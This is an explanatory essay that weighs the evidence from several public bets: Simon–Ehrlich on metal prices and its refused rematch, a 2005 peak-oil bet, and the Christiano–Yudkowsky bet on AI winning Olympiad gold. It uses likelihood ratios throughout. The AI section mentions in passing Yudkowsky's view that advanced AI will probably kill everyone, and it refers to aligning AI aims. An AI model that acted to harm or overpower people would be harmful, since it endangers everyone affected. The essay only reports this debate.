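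Hours of work are a sensible measure of what people can afford, but a poor measure of whether metals are becoming scarcer than other things, because almost everything gets cheaper in hours of work as pay rises. If pay grew at its average rate of the past century, a metal could become nearly a fifth more expensive relative to other goods over a decade without taking more hours of work to buy. Simon would win a bet on that metal by Pooley and Tupy's measure, although he would lose it under the terms he and Ehrlich signed.

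They justify leaving out war years by citing the clause that cancelled the bet in wartime. But they count the War on Terror as a war, which removes part of the commodity boom after 2000, including some of the years most favorable to Ehrlich. The highest ten-year return that Kiel and colleagues found was for 1998 to 2008, the last year of their data.

The choice of dates can reverse the result even if the measure stays the same. *Betting against* (2006), a blog post by a literary critic, reprices the basket with US Geological Survey figures and finds that Ehrlich would have won a bet from 1955 to 1980 and lost one from 1980 to 2005. Even the result of a very long bet can depend on its end date. Kirchner finds that Simon would have been clearly ahead for the first 99 years of a bet made in 1900, but that by 2024 only copper and nickel were cheaper than at the start. He attributes the change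 largely to China's industrialisation and the war in Ukraine.

These authors disagree less about the data than about which question to answer. Ehrlich would probably win a typical ten-year bet on the original terms by a small margin, but Simon was right, by a very large margin, that workers can afford more metal than they used to.

Ritchie finds that, with the possible exception of chromium, the prices of the five metals have moved up and down around a fairly steady level since 1900. Over the same period, yearly output rose 40-fold for copper and 250-fold for nickel. She calls the bet a poor test of the two worldviews because both were about the long run, but she moves towards Simon's view after looking at the longer record. That seems right. Steady prices don't support a forecast that metals will keep getting cheaper, but in his original challenge Simon claimed only that costs would not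 rise in the long run.

### How much a ten-year fall can show

A simple model shows why the bet could test some versions of Ehrlich's view much better than others. Suppose the price of the basket changes each year by an expected amount, the drift, plus a random amount that doesn't depend on earlier years. Economists call this a random walk. Suppose also that the typical random change, the volatility, is 15% a year, and that Simon expects a drift of −1% a year while Ehrlich expects +1%.

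Over ten years, the drift lowers prices by 10% if Simon is right and raises them by 10% if Ehrlich is. The random changes partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of time. After ten years, its typical size is 15% × √10, or about 47%, which is almost five times the drift that either man predicts.

The chance that the price ends up lower than it began is

P(fall) = Φ(−drift × √years / volatility)

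where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. (Strictly, the drift and volatility are those of the logarithm of the price.) Dividing Simon's probability of a fall by Ehrlich's gives the likelihood ratio.

| Ehrlich's expected drift | Length of bet | Chance of a fall if Simon is right | Chance of a fall if Ehrlich is right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1% a year | 10 years | 58% | 42% | 1.4 |
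| +1% a year | 100 years | 75% | 25% | 3.0 |
| +5% a year | 10 years | 58% | 15% | 4.0 |

If Ehrlich expected metals to become scarce slowly, the result provided about half a bit of evidence for Simon's view. A bystander who began at even odds should have moved to 58% confidence in Simon's view. Waiting a century would have raised that only to 75%.

If Ehrlich expected prices to rise by 5% a year, the same ten-year result provided two bits of evidence, and the bystander should have moved to 80% confidence in Simon's view. Growth of 5% a year raises prices by more than 60% in a decade, which is hard for random fluctuations to offset.

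The size of the fall adds a little more information. A fall of exactly 36% gives a ratio of about 1.5 against an expected drift of +1%, and about 5.6 against +5%.

Ehrlich's writing before the bet implied a figure much closer to 5% than to 1%. If an age of scarcity had begun before 1985, it should have raised metal prices by 1990. The bet was therefore a fair but far from decisive test of the claim that severe scarcity would come soon, and a very weak test of the claim that metals would eventually run short.

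### The assumptions behind the bet

These ratios depend on the model, and the model leaves out much of what happened to metals in the 1980s. Ehrlich needed several auxiliary assumptions to get from "the world is running out of resources" to "these five metals will cost more in September 1990". Prices had to track scarcity, start at normal levels, and not move much because of a recession or cartel. Ten years had to be long enough for the trend to outweigh the noise, and the five metals had to be typical of resources in general.

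The last of these held up well. Kirchner reports that Simon would also have won in the 1980s with an index of 42 commodities. Different materials might have changed how much Ehrlich paid, but he did not lose only because he picked the wrong five metals.

The assumption about starting prices failed. In *Betting the Future of the Planet*, a chapter of his history of the bet, Sabin (2013) notes that metal prices had mostly risen over the decade before 1980, and that Simon might not have won if the bet had started at another date. Tin was at a record high. The second oil shock had made energy-intensive commodities more expensive, as Meadows pointed out soon after the bet ended. *Betting against* compares buying metals in 1980 to buying shares in September 1929.

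A fall in prices is weaker evidence about scarcity if prices were likely to drop from a peak regardless of who was right. Suppose, for illustration, that the return to normal lowered prices by an extra 3% a year during the 1980s. The likelihood ratio then drops from 1.4 to 1.2 if Ehrlich expected a drift of +1%, and from 4 to 2.4 if he expected +5%. The bet is still evidence against scarcity steep enough to produce the +5% drift, but only a little more than one bit.

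A recession and a cartel both affected the result. Resources for the Future's *The Global Slump in Metals* describes prices sagging while consumption stagnated or fell across the Western world. An agreement between producing and consuming countries kept the price of tin up by holding stocks off the market. In 1985 the council that managed the agreement ran out of money, and the price fell by more than half within six months. The World Bank's *Real metal prices* shows tin's price falling faster after the collapse.

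Tin accounted for almost two-fifths of the basket's fall in real value. If tin had kept its 1980 value, the basket would still have lost about 24% after inflation, and Simon would have won anyway.

The collapse was also only partly luck, because people had responded to high tin prices as Simon said they respond to shortages. The high prices had encouraged mining in the Brazilian Amazon and led manufacturers to package food in aluminium and plastic, and both made the price harder to defend. The Adam Smith Institute's *Explaining the Ehrlich Simon bet once again* gives similar explanations for two other metals. A new process let miners extract copper from oxide ores they previously couldn't use, and China began to export more tungsten after the end of Maoism. Simon predicted none of these events, but the institute argues that he was betting that enough events of this kind would happen somewhere.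 The copper process fits that argument well, but the tungsten exports owe more to a change in Chinese politics than to a response to scarcity.

### Price as a measure of scarcity

The assumption that prices track scarcity is the hardest to judge. A price can fall because supply has grown or because buyers want less, and only the first means that a metal has become more abundant. Weak demand clearly contributed to the fall in prices in the 1980s. It can't explain prices over the whole century, because the world came to buy 40 times as much copper at about the same real price. The bet used only price, which is much weaker evidence than price and output together.

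Some of Ehrlich's defenders thought he should not have bet on prices. Meadows reports their argument that prices have almost nothing to do with physical scarcity until a resource is nearly gone, because governments, cartels and speculators distort them. They thought better measures would be the grade of ore being mined, the capital needed to produce a ton of pure metal, the effort needed to find the next deposit, or the environmental damage from mining. She adds that these numbers are not readily available, which would have made them awkward to bet on.

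The most obvious physical measure, the amount left in the ground, would have been worse than price. Mining companies report "reserves", but these are closer to a working stock than to the total in the ground. Proving a reserve costs money, so companies mostly do it for ore they expect to dig up within a few decades. According to Econlib, the world had estimated iron reserves of 19 billion metric tons in 1950 and smelted 11 billion over the next 30 years, yet by 1980 known reserves had risen to 93 billion.

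The economist Bryan Caplan, who often bets on his own views, argues in *Truth Serum* that a bet gets its force from mutual consent, so a loser who accepted the measure beforehand can't later claim to have really won. He is right about who won, and his argument counts against Ehrlich personally, since Ehrlich picked the metals and agreed to judge them by price. But two people can agree on a bad measure, and their agreement doesn't make the result more informative to anyone else. Much of Ehrlich's work was about food, and Ritchie finds it puzzling that he agreed to bet on metals at all.

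Ehrlich said afterwards that the bet didn't mean anything. In the reply Meadows quotes, he compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says all is well as he passes the tenth floor. "I still think the price of those metals will go up eventually," he said, but he called this a minor point. He was more worried about the planet's declining capacity to protect itself from human impacts.

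Ehrlich could reasonably keep that worry, because metal prices are very weak evidence about it. He could also reasonably think that metals might become scarce one day. But he needed to give up, or at least hold with much less confidence, the belief that scarcity was about to arrive. He fell back on the claim that it would arrive eventually, which no bet could settle because it had no date. In 1995 he and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet, with a set date, on trends other than metal prices.

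## The rematch Simon refused, and a later bet on oil

In an essay for Earth Day 1995, which Bradley (2014) reprints in *Happy Earth Day*, Simon agreed that a single bet like the one on metals "proves little". He therefore offered to stake a week's or a month's pay that almost any trend in "material human welfare" would improve, and to let his opponent choose the trend, the place and the year. His suggestions included life expectancy, the price of a natural resource and "some measure of air or water pollution".

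He also claimed that every measure of material and environmental welfare had improved, in the United States and in the world as a whole. He repeated this in the San Francisco Chronicle on 12 May 1995. The Scientist's *Notebook* reports that Ehrlich and Schneider took up the challenge in the same newspaper three days later, offering to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends that they expected to get worse over ten years.

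Bet On It's *The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch* gives the full list, which mostly compares 1994 with 2004. Five of the trends concerned the air: higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide, more nitrous oxide, more ozone near the ground and more sulfur dioxide from Asia. Ehrlich and Schneider also predicted "less fertile cropland per person" and per-person declines in soil, rice and wheat, firewood in developing countries, and ocean catches. They expected smaller rainforests and "fewer plant and animal species still extant". The last three trends were more deaths from AIDS, falling sperm counts and a wider wealth gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

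Simon refused all 15. Schneider quotes him telling the Chronicle that he did not offer to bet on "particular physical conditions such as the ozone layer". Simon later compared his forecast to predicting that athletes at the next Olympics would perform better on average than at the last. Ehrlich, he said, wanted to bet on "the conditions of the track, or the weather, or the officials" (1997 interview, quoted in Collins 2011, *The Simon-Ehrlich bet*). Simon would rather have bet on how long people live, how often they fall ill, how much food they have and how many die of skin cancer.

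The analogy is good, but it doesn't excuse the whole refusal. Simon had told opponents they could pick a measure of air pollution, and two of the 15 trends were in air pollutants that damage health. His own theory may explain why he turned those down. He thought pollution often gets worse while a poor country industrialises and improves once its people are rich enough to pay for cleaner air, a pattern economists call the environmental Kuznets curve. On that theory, sulfur dioxide in Asia could easily rise for ten years before it fell, so his offer to bet on air pollution went further than his beliefs did.

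### Who would have won

In *Care to Wager Again?*, Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021) worked out what would have happened if Simon had accepted the rematch. They also extended the comparison to the latest data they could find and tried the measures Simon preferred.

| Indicators | Period | Ehrlich and Schneider win | Simon wins | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 15 trends | 1994–2004 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
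| The 15 trends | 1994 to latest data | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Simon's welfare measures | 1994 to latest data | Skin cancer | All the others | – |

Simon would have lost $10,000 if the unclear trends were left out. More time would have helped him a little, since deaths from AIDS, for example, rose as Ehrlich and Schneider predicted but later fell steeply. Different indicators would have helped him far more. Life expectancy was 66.1 years in 1994, gained 2.6 years over the next decade and had reached 72.6 by 2018, and people ate more fish and more calories.

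Desrochers and colleagues conclude that events "largely validated" Simon's optimism. A supporter of Ehrlich could use the first row of the table to argue the opposite. Whoever chose the indicators could decide who won, because both lists consisted mainly of existing trends that neither man had much reason to expect to reverse within ten years.

Carbon dioxide is the clearest example. Its concentration had risen every year since regular measurements began in 1958, and Simon, who expected economies to keep growing, had no reason to think it would stop. He also welcomed the prospect of using less farmland, writing in *Resources and Population* (1996) that a growing population might need less land for farming, which would leave more for recreation and wilderness. He expected fish farms to be more productive than ocean fishing, so a smaller ocean catch per person would not have surprised him.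 The wealth gap would widen even if rich and poor gained by the same percentage. If one person has $100,000 and another has $1,000, a 20% gain for both widens the gap from $99,000 to $118,800.

Suppose Ehrlich gave each of the 15 trends a 99% chance of getting worse and Simon gave each a 95% chance. Each win for Ehrlich would then have a likelihood ratio of 99/95, or about 1.04, and eleven wins, even if independent, would add up to about two-thirds of a bit in Ehrlich's favor. The one trend Simon won would count for 2.3 bits in Simon's favor, because he gave that outcome a 5% chance and Ehrlich gave it only 1%. These figures are only an illustration, since both men were probably less sure about some trends than others. But they show why a score of 11 to 1 can be very weak evidence, and why counting wins is a poor way to combine the results of several bets.

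A few of the trends could have distinguished the two views. In a 1994 draft of a book chapter, *Bad Environmental and Resource Scares*, Simon mentioned a Danish study that found falling sperm counts and asked whether anyone would care to bet on it. Ehrlich and Schneider offered him almost exactly that bet, and he declined it along with the rest. In the same chapter he guessed that global warming would prove to be "simply another transient concern", so the temperature bet might also have been a fair test, except that its baseline would have been the average for 1992–1994, when the eruption of Mount Pinatubo had cooled the planet. Even someone who expected no long-term warming should have expected 2002–2004 to be warmer. The starting date would have favored Ehrlich, as the high metal prices of 1980 had favored Simon in the original bet.

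Simon's preferred measures had the same weakness as most of Ehrlich's. A rise in life expectancy would have been strong evidence against Ehrlich's 1968 prediction of mass starvation, but by 1995 he was not offering to bet that life expectancy would fall by 2004. If he expected environmental damage to hurt people only later, ten more years of better health would barely count against his view.

### Why the claims were so mild

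Bryan Caplan sides with Simon. In *Truth Serum* he argues that anyone can offer terms so lopsided that no sensible opponent would accept them. He also thinks the prospect of betting improved Ehrlich's thinking, since Ehrlich had earlier forecast famine but now made only "15 mild-mannered claims".

Betting probably did make the claims milder, but Ehrlich may not have become more reasonable. Anyone who wants to win a bet has a reason to choose the safest predictions, whatever they believe. One reader of Caplan's post compared the offer to betting that the Sun will rise tomorrow. If people offer only bets they are almost certain to win, their opponents learn very little about the beliefs that started the argument.

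Ehrlich and his wife Anne explained the offer differently. In a passage that Econlib quotes, they call it "betting foolishness" and say that one aim was to make Simon retract his claim that all trends in material or environmental welfare were positive. The 15 trends suited that aim well, because a single worsening trend, even an expected one, would refute a claim about every trend. Although the offer was a good reply to Simon's most sweeping statement, it was a poor test of his considered view that people would go on living better.

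### What prices leave out

Ehrlich died in March 2026, and a friend of thirty years defended him in Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet*. According to the friend, Ehrlich admitted that in 1980 he hadn't known enough economics to appreciate how markets drive down commodity prices, but he had also come to see the importance of public goods, such as clean air and a stable climate, which everyone shares and nobody can easily charge for. A shortage of copper raises its price, and people respond as Simon described. But when the climate becomes less stable, no price rises to prompt a response unless a government creates one, for example by taxing carbon.

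On this argument, the metals bet tested only half of the dispute. That seems right, and Geloso, who defends Simon, agrees. He writes in an article for the free-market research institute AIER that the bet addressed fears of running out of resources but not fears of pollution. A low price can even result from environmental damage. In the Bangor Daily News, Sabin gives the example of mining companies that remove mountaintops, which keeps energy cheap but destroys ecosystems. If the price of coal fell because of such mining, the fall would support Simon on scarcity and Ehrlich on the environment.

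The friend goes too far in saying that Ehrlich was "ultimately right". Ehrlich's larger claim was that environmental damage would seriously harm people, and the 15 trends covered mostly the damage. Simon's measures covered mostly people's welfare. As Sabin points out, both men could have been correct, with the environment deteriorating while human lives improved. They would have needed to bet on whether environmental decline would start to reverse the gains in welfare by a given date to test the link between the two.

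Even that bet would have missed part of the disagreement. In response to Simon's athletics analogy, Collins says that athletes who are already improving would improve more on a better track. Likewise, people in 2004 could be better off than in 1994 and still worse off than they would have been with cleaner air. A bet could test only the first comparison, because nobody can observe how people would have fared in 2004 with cleaner air.

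A pessimist may also lose a bet because people acted on the warnings. Simon liked to point out that American air and water were getting cleaner. Sabin replies that this happened partly because environmentalists' warnings led to regulation, such as the removal of lead from gasoline. Simon accepted a version of this point, writing that people who warn against "real trouble" help. If he had won a bet on American air pollution, it might have been because the warnings worked rather than because they were mistaken.

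Geloso's defence of Simon makes Simon's view harder to test. Simon thought markets solve environmental problems only where governments protect property rights and don't distort prices. Many governments subsidise fuel, and Geloso cites estimates that ending the subsidies would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 5% to 36%. He concludes that rising emissions vindicate Simon's arguments even though Simon would have lost the bets on them. The condition about governments is a reasonable auxiliary assumption, and Simon wrote it into the 1980 bet by excluding materials that governments controlled, but he left it out of his open offer in 1995. Trends can't test his view if improving and worsening ones both count as support for it.

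### The oil bet of 2005

Matthew Simmons, who ran a Houston investment bank for the energy industry, made a much bolder prediction. He believed in "peak oil", the theory that world production was about to start declining. In August 2005, when oil cost about $65 a barrel, he told the New York Times Magazine that prices would soar. John Tierney, a Times columnist, called to suggest a bet. As Tierney tells it in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Economic Optimism?* (2010), Simmons offered to bet $5,000 at even money that the price would average at least $200 a barrel over 2010, in 2005 dollars. Tierney and Rita Simon, Julian's widow, each put up half of the money against him.

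Oil reached $145 in the summer of 2008 and then fell below $50 in the recession. When a journalist asked Simmons that winter whether he was having second thoughts, he said, "God, no." Oil averaged just under $80 in 2010, or about $71 in 2005 dollars. Simmons had died that August, and the colleagues handling his affairs conceded the bet.

He gave a date and predicted a rise steep enough to distinguish from random price changes. To reach $200 by 2010, the price had to rise by about 25% a year. The random-walk model from the metals bet gives a rough idea of how much the result should count. The calculation assumes that the typical random change in the oil price is 30% a year, and compares several views with the view that prices had no trend.

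| View in 2005 | Chance of an average below $200 | Likelihood ratio in favor of no trend |
|---|---|---|
| No trend | 95% | – |
| Prices rise 3% a year | 93% | 1.03 |
| 50% chance of at least $200 | 50% | 1.9 |
| 90% chance of at least $200 | 10% | 9.5 |

Simmons needed a 50% chance of winning to break even, so the third row describes the least confident person who should have taken his side. His eagerness suggests that he was surer than that. His loss therefore gave at least about one bit of evidence against an imminent tripling of prices, and more than three bits if he was 90% sure. The actual price is stronger evidence than the loss alone, because $71 is so far below $200. Even for the person in the third row, it raises the ratio from 1.9 to about 3.3.

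The bet barely tested the milder view in the second row. Steve Andrews, a friend of Simmons who also believed in peak oil, said that Simmons had made "a bet too far" but was right that the era of cheap oil had ended. Andrews could reasonably go on believing this, but Simmons had bet on $200 oil by 2010, and anyone who had expected that needed to change their mind.

The recession is a weak excuse for Simmons's loss, because oil had peaked at $145 before the worst of it. That peak also means he would have lost with any other end date in those five years. In *Julian Simon and John Tierney Were Just Lucky, He Guesses*, Giberson points to an article on the peak-oil website The Oil Drum about whether the economists had been lucky. On the figures above, someone who expected no trend had a 95% chance of winning, so Tierney needed very little luck.

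Tierney's win is much weaker support for Julian Simon's view. Tierney admits that he knew little about Saudi oil and was following Simon's rule of betting against scarcity. But in 1980 Simon had bet that prices would not rise, and the real price of oil rose by about 9% between 2005 and 2010. Simmons would have won on those terms, but he lost because he had bet on a price of $200 a barrel.

Even if Tierney was right to conclude that "you can usually make money betting against" predictions of doom, it doesn't follow that people should ignore them. In Scientific American's *In defense of doom and gloom in an oil-price bet*, Philip Yam argues that the chance of having reached peak oil may be low, but the consequences of ignoring it could be huge. Someone who gave $200 oil a 10% chance should have refused Simmons's side of the bet at even money, but could still have had good reason to spend money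 on saving energy. Similarly, it is sensible to insure a house even though insurers usually make money by betting that houses won't burn down.

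## The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Simmons had named a price and a year, so Tierney easily found something to bet on. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about how AI will become extremely powerful, but they talked for many hours before they found a question to which they gave clearly different probabilities. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who helped develop methods for training AI models on human feedback. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone.

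Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Christiano expects it to be gradual and visible in the economy. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports his prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Yudkowsky expects AI to have little effect on the economy until it reaches some critical level of ability, and then to improve so abruptly that growth figures would give no warning. Still, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

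### The search for something to bet on

In a conversation on Discord in September 2021, Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, including benchmark scores, wages and the size of industries. He argued that if Yudkowsky's way of thinking about AI was better, Yudkowsky should be able to win a bet on something before the end. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know much about the years before the end. Both men mostly expected existing trends to continue in the near future, so they agreed about most of what would happen before the end, despite disagreeing sharply about the end itself.

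They did find questions that would have separated their views well. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling in four years, or someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. He guessed that a project of that size was about 20 times as likely on Christiano's view, so seeing one would be more than four bits of evidence for that view. But the answers might come very late. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he saw that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world ended, and that a payout just before the end would be unsatisfying.

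Christiano writes in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* that he and Yudkowsky also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky too could make a surprising prediction. They found nothing that would resolve in time, which left them with the bet on the Olympiad, a mathematics contest for school students.

### The forecasts

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for the best secondary-school mathematicians from each country. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to write proofs for three problems, each worth 7 points. According to Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks AI progress, about the top 8% win gold. Winning gold took five complete solutions in seven of the previous ten years and four in the other three.

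In late 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky doubled this to at least 16%. Christiano, who had been at the Olympiad in 2008, started at 4%. He then went through ten past exams, found that four solutions were enough for gold more often than he had remembered, and raised his estimate to 8%. The final terms covered the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 and required the AI to have been built before the contest it entered. Christiano kept 4% as his estimate for a stricter claim, that an AI would solve the "hardest problem" at one of these Olympiads. Yudkowsky gave no number for that claim.

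They staked no money. The winner would get what Christiano called epistemic credit, meaning that people should trust his forecasts a little more.

In February 2022, more than three years before the result, Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his mind. The first two columns of figures below are his, and the other two follow from them and his 8% forecast.

| Belief | Before | After a gold medal | After no gold medal | Likelihood ratio of a gold medal |
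|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 24% | 2.0 |
| Hard (abrupt) takeoff | 30% | 50% | 28% | 2.3 |

The fourth column helps check that a person's probabilities are consistent. Someone who would become much more worried if an unlikely event happened would have to become slightly less worried if it didn't.

Christiano also said the bet mostly tested one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it would show little about whether trends continue, because automated theorem proving barely had a trend, or about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in this one. A silver or bronze medal, which he thought much more likely than gold, would not change his views at all.

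Few bettors do this, and it is worth copying, because it leaves the loser less room for excuses.

### One bit, or an eighth of a bit

Yudkowsky gave a gold medal a 16% chance, and Christiano gave it 8%. The likelihood ratio was therefore 2, or one bit in Yudkowsky's favor. Without a gold medal, the ratio would have been 92/84, or about 1.1, which is about an eighth of a bit in Christiano's favor.

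The bet was likely to provide very little evidence. If Christiano's forecast was right, he had a 92% chance of gaining an eighth of a bit of evidence and an 8% chance of losing a whole bit, for an average gain of about 0.04 bits. If Yudkowsky's forecast was right, Yudkowsky's average gain was about 0.05 bits. Anyone choosing questions in 2022 should have expected to need 20 or more independent bets like this one to get one bit of evidence.

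Yudkowsky won the bet, but he also thought a gold medal unlikely. He gave it a 16% chance, which was only closer than Christiano's forecast. One reader who commented on Christiano's post gave it 30%, and so scored almost two bits better than Christiano and almost one bit better than Yudkowsky.

Christiano originally advised observers who had trusted the two men equally to give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold medal, or Christiano 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky if there was none. This treats credibility as money the two men can bet. Suppose each has 1,000 points, and they bet at 12%, the average of their two probabilities. If each stakes the amount he expects to make his points grow fastest in the long run, Christiano risks 333 points against Yudkowsky's 45. After a gold medal, Yudkowsky has 1,333 points and Christiano has 667, a ratio of 2 to 1. Otherwise,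 Christiano has 1,045 and Yudkowsky has 955, a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.

Another reader objected that doubling Yudkowsky's weight was far too much, given how little effort either man had put into the question, and suggested multiplying it by about 1.05 instead. Christiano largely agreed, moved the advice to a footnote, and added that it would be reasonable not to update much either way. He wrote that the bet compared two people who had each thought for a few hours, while observers want to know whose model of AI is right.

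He was right to withdraw it. The ratio of 2 applies to the two forecasts, and it carries over to the two broad views only if the forecasts followed from them. But Yudkowsky had doubled somebody else's number, and Christiano had looked through old exams. Suppose an observer thinks there is a one in five chance that the forecasts reflected the views, and that otherwise both views implied 12%. A gold medal then has a 12.8% chance on Yudkowsky's view and 11.2% on Christiano's. The ratio drops from 2 to 1.14, which is about a fifth of a bit of evidence.

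### The gold medals of July 2025

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) reports that both scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. Olympiad officials graded Google's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medalists grade its own. Both models wrote in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limit. A year earlier Google had reached silver with specialised systems that solved four problems. According to Google's account of that attempt, quoted by Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, people first translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

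Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained in a comment on the Manifold prediction market question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* how he would judge the bet. He would give no credit for partial solutions and would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He also admitted that he and Yudkowsky might not have been predicting the same event. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, and Christiano of an AI built before the Olympiad. Christiano would have given Yudkowsky's looser version a 10% chance. The difference didn't matter because the medals came in July.

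The two men had no money at stake in the bet. The market stood at 45% shortly before the result and would resolve to yes if either of them acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A reader's comment under the original post reports that it resolved to yes, "with Paul confirming".

Other people's questions about the same Olympiad had different answers. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* resolved to no because the winning models were unreleased. *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* required one of two AI mathematics competitions to recognise a winner, and traders paid 99.9 cents for a share worth a dollar if the answer was no. One of those competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge, required the AI to be open source. In 2021, Yudkowsky had worried that this "foolish little real-world obstacle" could hide a real ability. He and Christiano dropped the requirement from their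 bet, so unreleased models could count.

### Whether the medals taught anything

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the results were uninformative because of bad luck with the exam. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal".

| Problem in 2025 | Subject | Difficulty | Solved by both models |
|---|---|---|---|
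| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

AI systems had already solved harder problems than the first five. Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 for difficulty from that year's US olympiad, and AlphaProof, the main system behind the 2024 silver medal, had solved one rated 40. Problem 6 was far harder than either of those. Because the exam had no problems rated between 25 and 50, the new models had almost no chance to show a new ability. Epoch AI does credit them with reliability, because they submitted one proof per problem and all five proofs had no logical gaps.

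Before the contest, Epoch AI had already called medals "a fickle metric", because the threshold for gold depends on how well the human contestants do, and had warned that a gold medal might show nothing new. But it had also given only a 5% chance that a language model would find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6. Two language models then solved problem 3. The forecast assumed that problem 3 would be hard, as it usually is, but this one was not. Anyone can check the problem's difficulty rating, so this is a fair excuse, but people should still count the forecast as a miss.

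The ratings also measure difficulty for humans. Problem 1 was the easiest on the exam, yet none of the publicly available models that MathArena tested could solve it. The two winning models needed paragraphs of algebra for a step that Chen's solution covers in a sentence. The ratings are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the five problems required nothing new.

Even if Epoch AI is entirely right, its argument does little to defend Christiano's forecast. Epoch AI asked what people learned in July 2025 that they hadn't known in June, but the bet was about how far AI would get after early 2022. If models could already solve such problems before the Olympiad, they had reached that level even sooner. The easy exam doesn't help him much either, because his 8% estimate already allowed for one. He had written that with four attempts, one exam would probably be quite easy, and that this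 accounted for most of the chance of gold.

### The hardest problem

Christiano trusted his "hardest problem" forecast more than his medal forecast because medals depend so much on the exam. He would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing each exam, but thought it better to commit to a rule. Problem 6 would count as the hardest, but problem 3 would replace it if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. He thought a machine could solve many geometry and algebra problems by brute force, while hard combinatorics problems tend to need an original idea.

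The exception applied in 2024, when problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which almost no human contestant solved, but failed on problem 3. If the rule had always chosen problem 6, Christiano's forecast would have looked wrong, at least to a judge who overlooked the extra days AlphaProof took. The actual rule worked as he intended. Epoch AI describes AlphaProof's solution as a long and tedious case-by-case analysis, unlike any of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest, and neither gold-winning model solved it.

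Christiano was therefore right about the harder question, but his credit for it can't be measured because Yudkowsky never gave a probability. If Yudkowsky had said 8%, the likelihood ratio in Christiano's favor would have been 96/92, or 0.06 bits.

One reader of the original post, a former Olympiad silver medalist, saw that the two forecasts could have different outcomes. The reader pointed out that the 2015 exam had been full of problems that suit machines, and that an AI might have scored 35 points on it without coming close to solving problem 6. On the 2025 exam, two models scored 35 points and failed on problem 6.

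### Fast progress and abrupt progress

The result is strong evidence against the belief that AI would almost certainly fall short of gold by 2025. Christiano's forecast scored more than two and a half bits worse than a forecast of 50% would have. He had played down such a result before the contest, when he wrote that public progress in mathematics was near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks he knew well, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the forecast he most disagreed with. The second point is a good one, because someone who offers to bet on anything will tend to end up betting on his least accurate forecast, which makes losing that bet weaker evidence against his other forecasts.

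By his own terms, Christiano should now put a hard takeoff at less than the 50% his table implies. He had said his update would be "somewhat more limited" if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, and both conditions held.

His reason for the update was that he thought a gold medal would suggest that takeoff depends on engineering effort and on what people choose to work on, rather than on slow, smooth scaling. A narrow system built specially to win the Olympiad would have fitted that description. OpenAI instead credits general-purpose training methods and more computing time for each answer, which sounds much more like scaling. Google's score also rose from 28 points (four problems) to 35 (five problems) in a year, which is hardly a sudden leap.

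Progress can be much faster than expected and still be gradual. After the result, one commenter remarked that people had come to treat slow timelines and a smooth takeoff as one view because Christiano seemed to hold both. The gold medals count against the slow timelines. They are very weak evidence about smoothness and even weaker evidence about danger, since Christiano thinks the problem of giving AI the right aims has little to do with takeoff speed.

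### What AI has done in mathematics since

Soon after the gold medals, Litt (2025), the mathematician who later conceded his own bet on AI research papers, asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was clearly on the horizon. "Obviously not," he answered, noting that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem while good research takes months or years. In October 2026, Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI was publishing solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. In November 2026, sixteen months after Litt's answer, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis.

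This is much stronger evidence than the Olympiad about how fast AI has improved. It also seems to fit Yudkowsky's 2021 claim that the time AI takes to go from barely managing a narrow task to outdoing the best humans would keep getting shorter. But he also foresaw Christiano's answer, that the times were shortening along a trend anyone could have drawn. Both men gave probabilities for the Olympiad, a less important event, but neither wrote one down for research results like these by 2026, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for them.

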